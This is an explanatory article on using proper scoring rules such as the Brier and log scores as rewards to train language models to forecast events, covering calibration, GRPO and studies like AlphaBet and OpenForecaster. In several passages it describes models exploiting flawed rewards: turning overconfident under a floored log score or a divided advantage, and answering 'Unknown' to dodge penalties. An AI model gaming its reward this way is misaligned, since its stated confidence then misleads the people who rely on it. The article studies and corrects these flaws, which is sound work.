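# Scoring language models' forecasts of multiple outcomes, numbers and whole distributions

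## Probability forecasts and scores that reward honest ones

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow or a 20 per cent chance that a bill passes this year. A scoring rule is a formula that grades the forecast using only the forecast and the actual outcome. The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1950, Brier wanted a score that dishonest forecasters could not game, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Economists and psychologists later used the same mathematics to elicit people's beliefs.

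Since 2025, several groups have also used these formulas as the reward when training large language models (programs that write text one word-fragment, or token, at a time) to predict real events. Nearly all of that work has used yes/no questions. Questions with many possible answers or a numerical answer are harder to score and to train on, and the methods for them build on the yes/no case.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

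When a forecaster reports a distribution P and the outcome is y, the score S(P, y) is a penalty, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase its reward, uses the negative of this score as the reward. A forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution Q can calculate the expected penalty of each possible report under Q. The score is proper if, whatever Q is, no report has a lower expected penalty than Q itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

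A score can be proper without being strictly proper. For example, a score might give a forecast one penalty point when the outcome falls on the other side of 50 per cent, and none otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.3 whether they report 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99. No report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, so the score is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because an exaggerated report does equally well.

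For a yes/no question, let y be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p be the stated probability of yes. The Brier score is (p − y)². If yes has true probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the report. It is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the lowest expected score a forecaster can get. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 90 per cent chance. Average Brier scores from two different sets of questions are therefore weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

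The other common choice is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It too is strictly proper. In practice the two scores differ at the extremes, since a Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

### Why paying for correct answers is not enough

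Most reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "yes" is right with probability 0.7, a model that answers "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7 whether it says it is 70 or 99 per cent sure. The Brier score, on which lower is better, distinguishes the two reports, with an expected score of 0.21 for the honest 70 per cent and 0.294 for the overconfident 99 per cent.

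Training on correctness also distorts how often the model gives each answer. If "yes" is correct with probability 0.7, a model that says "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always says "yes" is right with probability 0.7. The expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so, as *SanSi* (2026) describes for a model that chooses among listed options, such a reward trains the answer and not the probability. Penalising the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome also favours overconfidence, because a report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 receives only 0.30.

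Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect of adding a Brier term on a model's stated confidence to its training reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, and removed some of the passages so that the model had real reason for doubt. They measured expected calibration error, which groups forecasts into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with how often the predicted outcomes occurred, and averages the gaps. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while adding the Brier term gave 62.1 per cent and 0.03. On six other question sets, which neither version had trained on, the correctness-only model had a calibration error of 0.46, worse than the untrained model's 0.40, and the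 model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.21.

Calibration alone is a weak standard, though. If 28.5 per cent of a set of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who gives each one a probability of 0.285 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.204, and anyone who can tell which events are more likely will get a lower, better score. A strictly proper score rewards both calibration and this ability.

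### Training on resolved questions

The raw material is a stock of questions whose outcomes are already on record but fall after the end of the model's own training data. For each question the researchers fix an earlier cutoff date and give the model only evidence from before it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, who trained one model under five different strictly proper rules, describe the loop most plainly. It is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics:

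1. The model reads the question and the evidence and writes several complete answers, or rollouts (eight per question in that paper, four in some others). Because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the rollouts differ in their reasoning and in the probability at the end.
2. A program extracts the final probability from each rollout and computes its reward from the known outcome.
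3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. What remains is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and the tokens of below-average rollouts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Nobody grades the reasoning itself. It changes only through the forecasts it leads to.

As an example of this loop, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, four rollouts end in forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

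| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average over both outcomes | Same average, after dividing by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 | +0.33 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 | −0.73 |

The best forecast, 0.7, does not earn the highest reward on any single outcome. If the event happens, the update pushes hardest toward 0.9, and if it does not, toward 0.4. Only the average over both outcomes favours 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives a more extreme example with a die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but a training step in which a six comes up gives the highest reward to a forecast of 1.0. One outcome is a noisy signal of a probability, so the model needs many outcomes for the noise to average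 out.

The last column shows the effect of dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does. This division helps to steady training on mathematics. In the example, though, the rewards vary more when the unlikely "no" occurs, so dividing shrinks the large penalty that should discourage the 0.9 forecast, and 0.9 ends up with the highest average. The reward is still proper, but the update no longer favors the forecast with the highest expected reward.

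Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this happens in practice. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of yes answers, and trained a minimal model to pick a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With the division, the model learned to answer 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it, and its calibration error was 0.239. With the mean subtracted and no division, the error was 0.002. Accuracy at a 50 per cent threshold was 0.75 either way, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A language model that predicted the results of gene-editing experiments behaved the same way, with a calibration error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

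Rollouts that contain no usable forecast need a separate rule, because proper scores apply only to valid forecasts. The penalty must be worse than the one for honestly admitting ignorance. Suppose a missing answer received a Brier penalty of 0.2. If the true probability is q, an honest forecast receives an average penalty of q(1 − q), which exceeds 0.2 when q is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The model would then do best by giving no forecast on the most uncertain questions. Turtel and colleagues (2026) gave invalid output a Brier penalty of 1, the same as the worst possible forecast. For the log score, they limited valid probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which made the worst valid penalty about 6.9, and gave invalid output a penalty of 8.

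A heavy penalty for invalid output lowers the group's average reward, which raises the other rollouts' advantages. If the 0.4 rollout in the table had been gibberish with a reward of −1, and the event had happened, all three remaining rollouts would have had positive advantages, even the mediocre 0.6. This would teach the model to answer, but the step would distinguish less clearly between good and mediocre forecasts. The distortion is probably small when invalid output is as rare as it was in the 2026 experiments, at most 0.27 per cent of held-out forecasts.

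### What the yes/no experiments found

The later work starts from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They took 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as crowd probabilities, and attached news headlines from before a random date while each question was open. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. A second round added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

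Training was fragile. Under standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of the forecasts fell below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Dropping the division by the standard deviation cut that share to 7.9 per cent, but some of the model's text then became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for both. On 1,265 later questions their best system scored 0.190, against 0.215 for the same model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 (then a leading reasoning model) and 0.151 for the market price. Its calibration error was 0.062, against 0.093 for o1. Part of the gain came from averaging, because the 0.190 is the score of an ensemble of seven forecasts, and its margin over o1 is significant only at the 5 per cent level. The improvement over the untrained model is the result that has held up best.

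In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the log score as the reward. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family, seven times as large but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained models to state the probability that a team will win at any point in an American football game, with the betting market as the reference. A Brier reward on the actual result failed. They attribute this to the noisiness of a single result as a target and to the training updates, which act on the model's written reasoning as well as its final number and made the reasoning incoherent. They instead scored forecasts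 against the share of past games won from a comparable situation, and kept the updates from affecting the reasoning, either by having the model state its forecast directly or by masking the gradient. With both changes, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the market's calibration.

Replacing the outcome with a good estimate of the true rate is sound in principle. In the worked example, a target of 0.7 would produce the fourth column of the table at every step, with no swings. But the estimate has to come from comparable situations, and there are thousands of these in football but none for a question about one particular election or treaty. Singh and colleagues also found that a simple table-based estimator had the same Brier score as their trained model, so in this setting the language model added little beyond the past win rates. Their negative finding contrasts with the gains that the Turtel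 groups got from single outcomes. One plausible reason is that all the plays of a game share one final result, so a large set of plays contains far fewer independent outcomes than plays.

Levy's own experiments support the same conclusion about noise, but more tentatively. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and replaced it with the result of one coin flip weighted by that percentage. In one of two runs with different flips, the model learned nearly as well as it did from the true answers, but in the other it did little better than a model that got no reward for correctness. For real events he used market prices as the target, which removes the randomness of a single outcome but limits the model to learning what the crowd already believes.

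In the newest work, *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that runs its own searches during each rollout. Earlier systems, including the one that Jeen and colleagues built at the forecasting company Mantic, fixed the evidence before training began. The reward is one minus the Brier score, and a rollout that never submits a forecast gets 0.55, below the 0.75 that a 50 per cent guess earns. Training lowered calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions with a submitted forecast from 79 per cent to nearly all. The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than that of every frontier model in the comparison, the closest being Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. The market had not settled these questions, and the models could not see its price,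 so the calibration gain is more persuasive than the ranking.

### Which, and how much

All of these experiments use yes/no questions, a format that fits many real forecasting problems badly. One of the 2026 training questions was whether a March report would show American consumer prices up at least 4.0 per cent on the year. The report gives a number, but the question reduces it to yes or no, so a model that expected 3.9 per cent and a model that expected 1 per cent can both answer "unlikely" and receive similar rewards, even though one had a much better picture of the economy. An election with five candidates could be split into five yes/no questions, but nothing in that format makes the five probabilities add up to one.

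Extending yes-or-no forecasts to other kinds of outcome is formally simple. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define the general task as predicting a distribution over the possible outcomes, with the single probability of yes as a special case. Experiments have been slower to move beyond yes-or-no questions. *Future-as-Label* tested only binary outcomes and left richer ones for later, and nine months on, Afifi and colleagues still list categorical outcomes as future work.

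## Questions with a fixed list of answers

A five-candidate election calls for one forecast made of five probabilities that add up to one. In general, a question lists K answers, exactly one of which will prove right, and the forecaster reports a vector p = (p₁, …, p_K), where p_k is the probability of answer k. Both yes/no scores extend to this case. If answer y occurs,

multiclass log score = −ln p_y

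multiclass Brier score = Σ (p_k − o_k)²,

where the sum runs over all K answers and o_k is 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others.

On a question with two answers, the multiclass Brier score is double the yes/no version because it counts the same error twice, once for yes and once for no. A fifty-fifty forecast gets 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1. Researchers call both versions the "Brier score", so it's worth checking which one a published figure uses.

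### Why both scores reward honesty

Suppose the forecaster believes the probabilities are q = (q₁, …, q_K). For the Brier score, each answer repeats the yes/no calculation. Answer k occurs with probability q_k, so its expected squared gap is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). Adding up over the answers gives

expected Brier score = Σ (p_k − q_k)² + Σ q_k(1 − q_k).

Only the squared distance between p and q depends on the report, and it is zero only when p = q. The score is therefore strictly proper, and any report other than the honest one worsens the expected score by exactly that squared distance.

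The expected log score also splits into two parts:

−Σ q_k ln p_k = Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k) − Σ q_k ln q_k.

The part that depends on the report, Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k), is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = p_k / q_k gives

Σ q_k ln(p_k / q_k) ≤ Σ (p_k − q_k) = 1 − 1 = 0,

and the left-hand side is minus the relative entropy. The log score is therefore strictly proper too. This proof uses the fact that the reported probabilities add up to one. The Brier proof does not, and the difference matters once a model writes the vector itself.

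The Brier and log scores can rank two forecasters differently. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). One forecaster moves 0.15 from the third answer to the second and reports (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). Another moves 0.17 from the first answer to the second and reports (0.33, 0.47, 0.2). Compared with reporting the true probabilities, the first forecast raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.045 and the second raises it by 0.058. The expected log penalty rises by 0.156 for the first and 0.073 for the second, so the order is reversed. The Brier increase depends only on the size of the shift, while the log increase also depends on how small the underrated probability became. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, and are only guaranteed to agree that the true distribution is best.

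### Locality

Ines and Omar forecast a race between candidates A, B and C. Ines reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Omar reports (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Winner | Log score, Ines | Log score, Omar | Brier score, Ines | Brier score, Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.61 | infinite | 0.98 | 1.50 |

If A wins, Omar and Ines get the same log score, because both gave A a probability of 0.5. Omar gets a worse Brier score, because he put all his remaining probability on one losing candidate, while Ines divided hers between two. The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score is not.

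The Brier score can be written as 1 − 2p_y + Σ p_k², where p_y is the probability given to the correct answer and the sum runs over all the answers. Without the sum, the score would reward overconfidence, as the absolute difference does for yes/no questions. For questions with three or more answers, the log score is essentially the only proper score that is local, meaning that it depends on p_y alone. With two answers, every score is local, because the probability of yes determines the probability of no.

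Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for locality, the property that a score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Du calls a score implausible if a forecast can receive the worse score however much more probability it gave to the actual outcome than another forecast did. The Brier score is implausible in this sense. In a race with ten candidates, suppose one forecaster gives the eventual winner 0.1 and a single rival 0.9, and another gives the winner 0.01 and each of the nine others 0.11. The first forecast gets the worse Brier score, 1.62 against 1.09, even though it gave the winner ten times the probability. The log score always favours the forecast that gave the winner more probability. Du also argues that the log score has a direct meaning, because the gap between two forecasters' total log scores gives the ratio of the probabilities they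 assigned to everything that happened. A gap in Brier scores has no comparable interpretation.

The usual objection to the log score is that its penalty can be infinite, as the table shows, so one confident miss can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a small model for fast choices among listed options, gives this as a reason to prefer the Brier score. The Brier penalty is bounded and applies to the probability itself, which is the number users act on. The model trains on a weighted mix of both scores. The ten-candidate example is also a weaker objection to the Brier score than it looks, because the forecaster who scored worse had put 0.9 on a candidate who lost, and that forecast would have badly misled anyone who relied on it. Du's objection concerns the score on a single outcome, whereas a training reward needs the right average over outcomes,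 which both scores have.

Neither score takes the order of the answers into account, so neither gives credit for a near miss when the answers are, say, ranges of a number.

### When the written vector is not a distribution

Some models compute a probability for every option in a final layer that forces the probabilities to add up to one. A model that writes its forecast as text can leave out an option or give probabilities that don't add up to one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives an example in which they add up to 1.1.

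The log score doesn't work on raw numbers that haven't been rescaled to add up to one, because a model that writes 1 for every answer gets a perfect score whatever happens. With the Brier score, reporting its actual probabilities is still the only way for a model to get the best expected score, because the proof of this doesn't assume that the reported numbers add up to one.

Most systems repair the vector before scoring it. A repair keeps the score proper if it leaves valid vectors unchanged and turns every other vector into a valid distribution without using the outcome. No vector can then have a better expected score than the honest one, q, because the rule always scores a distribution, and no distribution has a better expected score than q.

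Dividing each number by the total passes this test. The score is no longer strictly proper for the original numbers, since (1, 0.6, 0.4) scores the same as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but it is strictly proper for the distribution after division. Dividing works poorly when the model omits an answer. If a model's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but it writes only 0.5 and 0.3, dividing by 0.8 gives (0.625, 0.375, 0). The expected Brier score is then 0.061 worse than for the full forecast, and the expected log score is infinite. Giving the missing 0.2 to the omitted answer would have recovered the original probabilities exactly. It is therefore better to assign the missing probability to the omitted answer when the model leaves one out, and to divide when the model lists every answer but the numbers don't sum to 1.

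Wang and colleagues tested whether the model or a program should make the probabilities add up to one. They asked models for a distribution over the options of multiple-choice exam questions and measured the yes/no Brier score of the confidence in the top answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.393 when nothing required the probabilities to add up to one, 0.247 when the prompt required it, and 0.199 when a program divided them by their total instead. GPT-4.1 scored 0.236, 0.163 and 0.159 in the same three conditions. Dividing by the total gave the best calibration for both models, but made the confidences slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They add that the gain came from the harder exams.

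Instead of repairing an invalid vector, a scorer can penalize it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did both when they trained the forecasting agent AlphaBet in *ALPHABET*. A program sets negative entries to zero, divides by the total and computes the Brier score. It then subtracts up to 1 for format errors, and a third of that depends on whether the original total was between 0.95 and 1.05. They prove that the penalty leaves the best forecasting policy unchanged as long as some optimal policy also passes every format check. This condition is mild because an honest model can always write its probabilities in the correct format. The proof covers only the optimum, however, and the penalty still affects training. A third of a point is about four times the 0.08 that Omar's report would lose on average if Ines were right, so the model may learn more about formatting than forecasting early in training.

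Rejecting the output for a fixed penalty is also safe if, as with yes/no questions, the penalty is worse than the score for admitting ignorance. Giving all K answers equal probability has a Brier score of 1 − 1/K, so a penalty of 1 is always enough. For the log score the threshold is ln K, or about 2.1 with eight answers. AlphaBet gives unusable output the worst possible score, which is 2 for Brier. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), in which a language model predicts which of eight speed-up ranges a program change will fall into, gives unreadable output a reward of zero. A readable forecast gets 1 minus its Brier score, plus another 1 if its top range is right. With the Brier score summed over the ranges, an honest forecast gets at least 0.25 on average, which is more than garbled output gets. But a confident miss gets −1, so a garbled rollout can end up above its group's average, in which case the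 update reinforces it.

Wang and colleagues also trained models, giving a reward of −1 to any vector that did not add up to one. For valid vectors they used the reward from Damani and colleagues, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence in that answer. Here the answer is the option with the highest probability, and the other probabilities affect the reward only through the total. If a model's actual estimate is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it gets the same reward for writing (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This reward can train the top probability, but it gives no incentive to get the others right.

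Scoring only one answer can also reward forecasters for choosing an unlikely one. The forecasting benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026) asks for one option and a confidence c, and gives a score of (1 − c)² if the option is right and c² if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an answer probability q and reports it honestly has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is lowest for answers that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. With beliefs of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the expected score is 0.24 for naming the most likely answer and 0.19 for naming the least likely. This does little harm in a benchmark where models name the answer they think most likely, but as a training reward it would teach a model to name unlikely answers. Damani and colleagues' reward prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer, which makes the expected reward q², highest for the most likely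 answer.

### Probability floors

A training reward must be finite, so anyone who trains with the log score has to limit it. In their log-score runs, Ye and colleagues raised the correct answer's probability to 0.001 whenever it was lower, which limits the loss to about 6.9. They note that this floored score is not exactly proper over all reports.

A two-answer case shows why. Suppose a model believes the probabilities are (0.998, 0.002). An honest report has an expected loss of

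0.998 × 0.0020 + 0.002 × 6.21 = 0.0144.

If it reports (1, 0) instead, it loses nothing when the favourite wins and 6.91 otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.002 × 6.91 = 0.0138, so claiming certainty scores better. The floor raises the 0 to 0.001, so the scored vector is (1, 0.001), which adds up to more than one. This is a much smaller version of the loophole in scoring raw numbers.

Ye and colleagues prove this for beliefs below the floor, but the incentive is also distorted somewhat above it. With two answers, reporting zero gives a better expected score for any belief below about 0.0027, which is the floor multiplied by e. The gain is negligible on a single yes/no question, but it grows with the number of answers. Suppose a model believes one answer has a probability of 0.955 and fifty others have 0.0009 each. Reporting certainty in the first answer lowers its expected loss by 0.044,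 so the model gets its best expected score by hiding its 4.5 per cent doubt.

Limiting the forecast instead of the score avoids the problem. Turtel and colleagues limit the stated probability of yes to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the probabilities of yes and no still add up to one. A report of certainty then counts as 0.999, and its expected loss in the example is 0.0148, which is worse than the loss from an honest report. For longer lists, raising every entry to at least the floor and then dividing by the total has the same effect, as long as the model's beliefs are all at or above the floor. The Brier score, which AlphaBet's main training run used, needs no floor.

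### Training on listed answers

The simplest way to train a model on the Brier score doesn't require computing the score. *SanSi* describes a model that computes a probability for every option, samples one as its answer, and receives 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that answer. The model samples option k with probability p_k, and the resulting parameter update is (o_k − p_k) times the gradient of ln p_k, where o_k is 1 if option k is right and 0 if not. Since p_k times the gradient of ln p_k is the gradient of p_k, the average update is Σ (o_k − p_k) times the gradient of p_k, the same as the update from minimising half the Brier score. Over three runs, this training averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.076, against 72.0 per cent and 0.093 for ordinary supervised training on the same task. Calibration error was lower in every run.

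Wang and colleagues trained models using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation to compare three answer formats: one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a confidence for each, and a full distribution. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the yes/no Brier scores on the exam questions were 0.340, 0.283 and 0.228 respectively, at nearly the same accuracy. The full distribution also did best with two other small models. Much of its advantage existed before training, when prompting alone gave scores of 0.426, 0.392 and 0.247. Training improved the full distribution's score by only 0.019. The exam questions have settled answers, so the models were learning to judge their own knowledge, not the chances of future events.

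AlphaBet is the most substantial experiment on real events. Its questions come from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which pairs resolved Polymarket events with an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles, so that an agent can research each event as if on an earlier date. The training set has 1,028 events, 645 of them with more than two answers. Each event appears at several dates, which makes 3,965 forecasting tasks. The base model is GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. It produces 16 rollouts per task, and in each one it searches for and reads articles before giving a probability for each listed answer. The reward is the negative multiclass Brier score plus the format penalty.

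The test set has 230 later events, with about eight possible answers on average. FutureX is a separate benchmark of forecasting questions.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo, Brier | Forecast-Dojo, accuracy | FutureX, Brier | FutureX, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
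| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

The untrained model picked the right answer nearly twice as often as chance, yet its Brier score was barely better than that of equal probabilities. It had useful information but turned it into poor probabilities. To separate search from forecasting, Ye and colleagues saved the articles each version of the model found and had both versions forecast from them. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Switching to the articles the trained model found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the gain from training therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The market's forecasts are still much better, with a Brier score of 0.498 on the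 same test events in the Forecast-Dojo paper.

The AlphaBet experiments also extend Bereket and Leskovec's finding about dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that with many answers, the division trains the model toward a distorted target. Each believed probability q_k is divided by the spread of the rollouts' rewards when answer k occurs, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For example, beliefs of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 give a target of about (0.67, 0.20, 0.13), which is overconfident. Other spreads can flatten the forecast or move probability between answers, so overconfidence is not inevitable, though it did appear in their runs.

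They trained with each score as the reward, with and without the division, and compared the four models after the same number of steps, where lower is better on both measures:

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | 2.005 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | 1.515 |
| Log, floored | yes | 0.779 | 2.127 |
| Log, floored | no | 0.687 | 1.542 |

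Part of the gap in the Brier rows comes from invalid forecasts. The model trained with the division produced 121 of them out of 3,188, and the other model produced 3. On questions where both models gave valid forecasts, the division still made both scores significantly worse, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

The same table also compares the Brier and log scores as rewards. Without the division, the model trained on the Brier score did slightly better on both measures, including the log score that the other model was trained on. The gaps are small, which suggests that on lists of this length the choice of reward matters much less than the division. Such small gaps, from one run of each kind, do not show that the Brier reward is better.

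## Questions whose possible answers are not listed

In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament confirmed a new prime minister. A forecasting question about the vote could list the likely candidates, but someone would have to draw up the list, and the winner might not be on it. The question could instead be "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister?", and the model would name a person and give the probability that the name is right. A forecast such as "Yulia Svyrydenko, 0.4" is only part of a distribution, because it leaves the other 0.6 of the probability unassigned.

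Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions of this kind (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). They give two reasons for preferring such questions to yes/no questions. First, a guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning, while a guess at an open question is rarely right. Second, people write prediction-market questions by hand, while a program can turn the daily news into tens of thousands of open questions.

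### Rewarding an answer and its probability together

Let c be the confidence that the model states and q the true probability that its answer is right. The reward is

2c − c² if the answer is right,

−c² if it is wrong.

A confidence of zero earns 0 whatever happens, full confidence earns +1 or −1, and a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.51 or −0.09. Chandak and colleagues derive this from the multiclass Brier score by giving every unnamed answer a probability of zero. The penalty is then (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 + c² for a wrong one, and subtracting it from 1 gives the reward. They call the result a Brier score, although higher is better. Its average is

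q(2c − c²) − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)².

For any answer, the best confidence is c = q, and any other confidence lowers the average score by (c − q)². An honest forecast scores q² on average, which rises with q, so the model should also name its most probable answer. Damani and colleagues use the same formula as a training reward.

The log score can't replace the Brier score here. If the reward were one point for a right answer minus the yes/no log score of the confidence, an honest forecast at 50 per cent would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore get a higher reward for the absurd answer whenever its best guess had a probability below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus for correctness removes this problem, because the log penalty has no upper limit. A probability floor of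 0.001 would cap the penalty, but the bonus would then have to be about 7 points.

Even the Brier version of the reward gives a model no incentive to report its probabilities for other answers. Suppose one model gives Svyrydenko 0.5 and a single rival 0.45, while another gives Svyrydenko 0.5 and ten other people 0.05 each. Both do best to write "Svyrydenko, 0.5", and both earn 0.25 on average, although only the first has a clear second choice. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the zero for unnamed answers is technically incorrect and that a forecaster should ideally report every guess.

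### Training OpenForecaster

The training questions come from about 248,000 news articles that five outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article. A second model rejected questions that the article did not settle, kept the best one per article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. About 52,000 of the 745,000 candidate questions remained. The answers are short and never numbers; about 45 per cent are people's names and 20 per cent are places. Removing the giveaways was necessary because training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse.

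The base model, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters. For each question, it received up to five news excerpts, all published at least a month before the resolution date. Chandak and colleagues trained it using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

They compared three rewards. Rewarding only correct answers led to such poor confidences that the average Brier reward was negative, worse than always stating zero confidence. The Brier reward alone improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model then answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on about 40 per cent of samples. Under this reward, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores at most 0.0025 on average, and its average reward is negative if the stated confidence is above 10 per cent. Answering "Unknown" at zero confidence always scores zero, so the model loses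 very little by not guessing.

They added a further point for a right answer, which makes the average reward q + q² − (c − q)². Honest confidence is still best, because the added q does not depend on c. But the 5 per cent guess now has an average reward of 0.0525 at honest confidence, and the average is still positive at any confidence up to about 28 per cent. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent and accuracy rose, with no loss on the Brier reward.

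In a smaller comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained the same base model on 20,000 open questions, 20,000 yes/no questions, or 10,000 of each, and tested all three versions on 207 open questions from July 2025. Before training, the model got 19.3 per cent right and averaged −0.009 on the Brier reward, slightly worse than if it had always stated zero confidence. Training on open questions raised these figures to 22.4 per cent and 0.086. Training on yes/no questions raised the Brier reward only to 0.004, and training on the mixture raised it to 0.065. A forecaster that is right 22.4 per cent of the time and always states 0.224 would earn 0.050, so the confidences of the model trained on open questions carry some information about which of its answers are right. However, training on open questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so the final run included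 some yes/no questions.

The final test used 302 open questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five outlets that had supplied no training articles. OpenForecaster earned a higher Brier reward than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about fifteen times as many parameters. It was more accurate than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but less accurate than several other large ones. The test questions came from nearly the same recipe as the training questions, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the format. The FutureX benchmark is a better check because other researchers wrote it. OpenForecaster had the highest accuracy and nearly the best Brier reward in the FutureX comparison, but that comparison used only 86 questions.

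Much of the improvement comes from the model becoming less confident in its wrong answers. One question asked which country would face a new 25 per cent American tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. The untrained model answered South Korea with a confidence of 0.85 and scored −0.72. Partway through training, the model still answered incorrectly, but with a confidence of 0.6, and scored −0.36.

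### Matching free text to the truth

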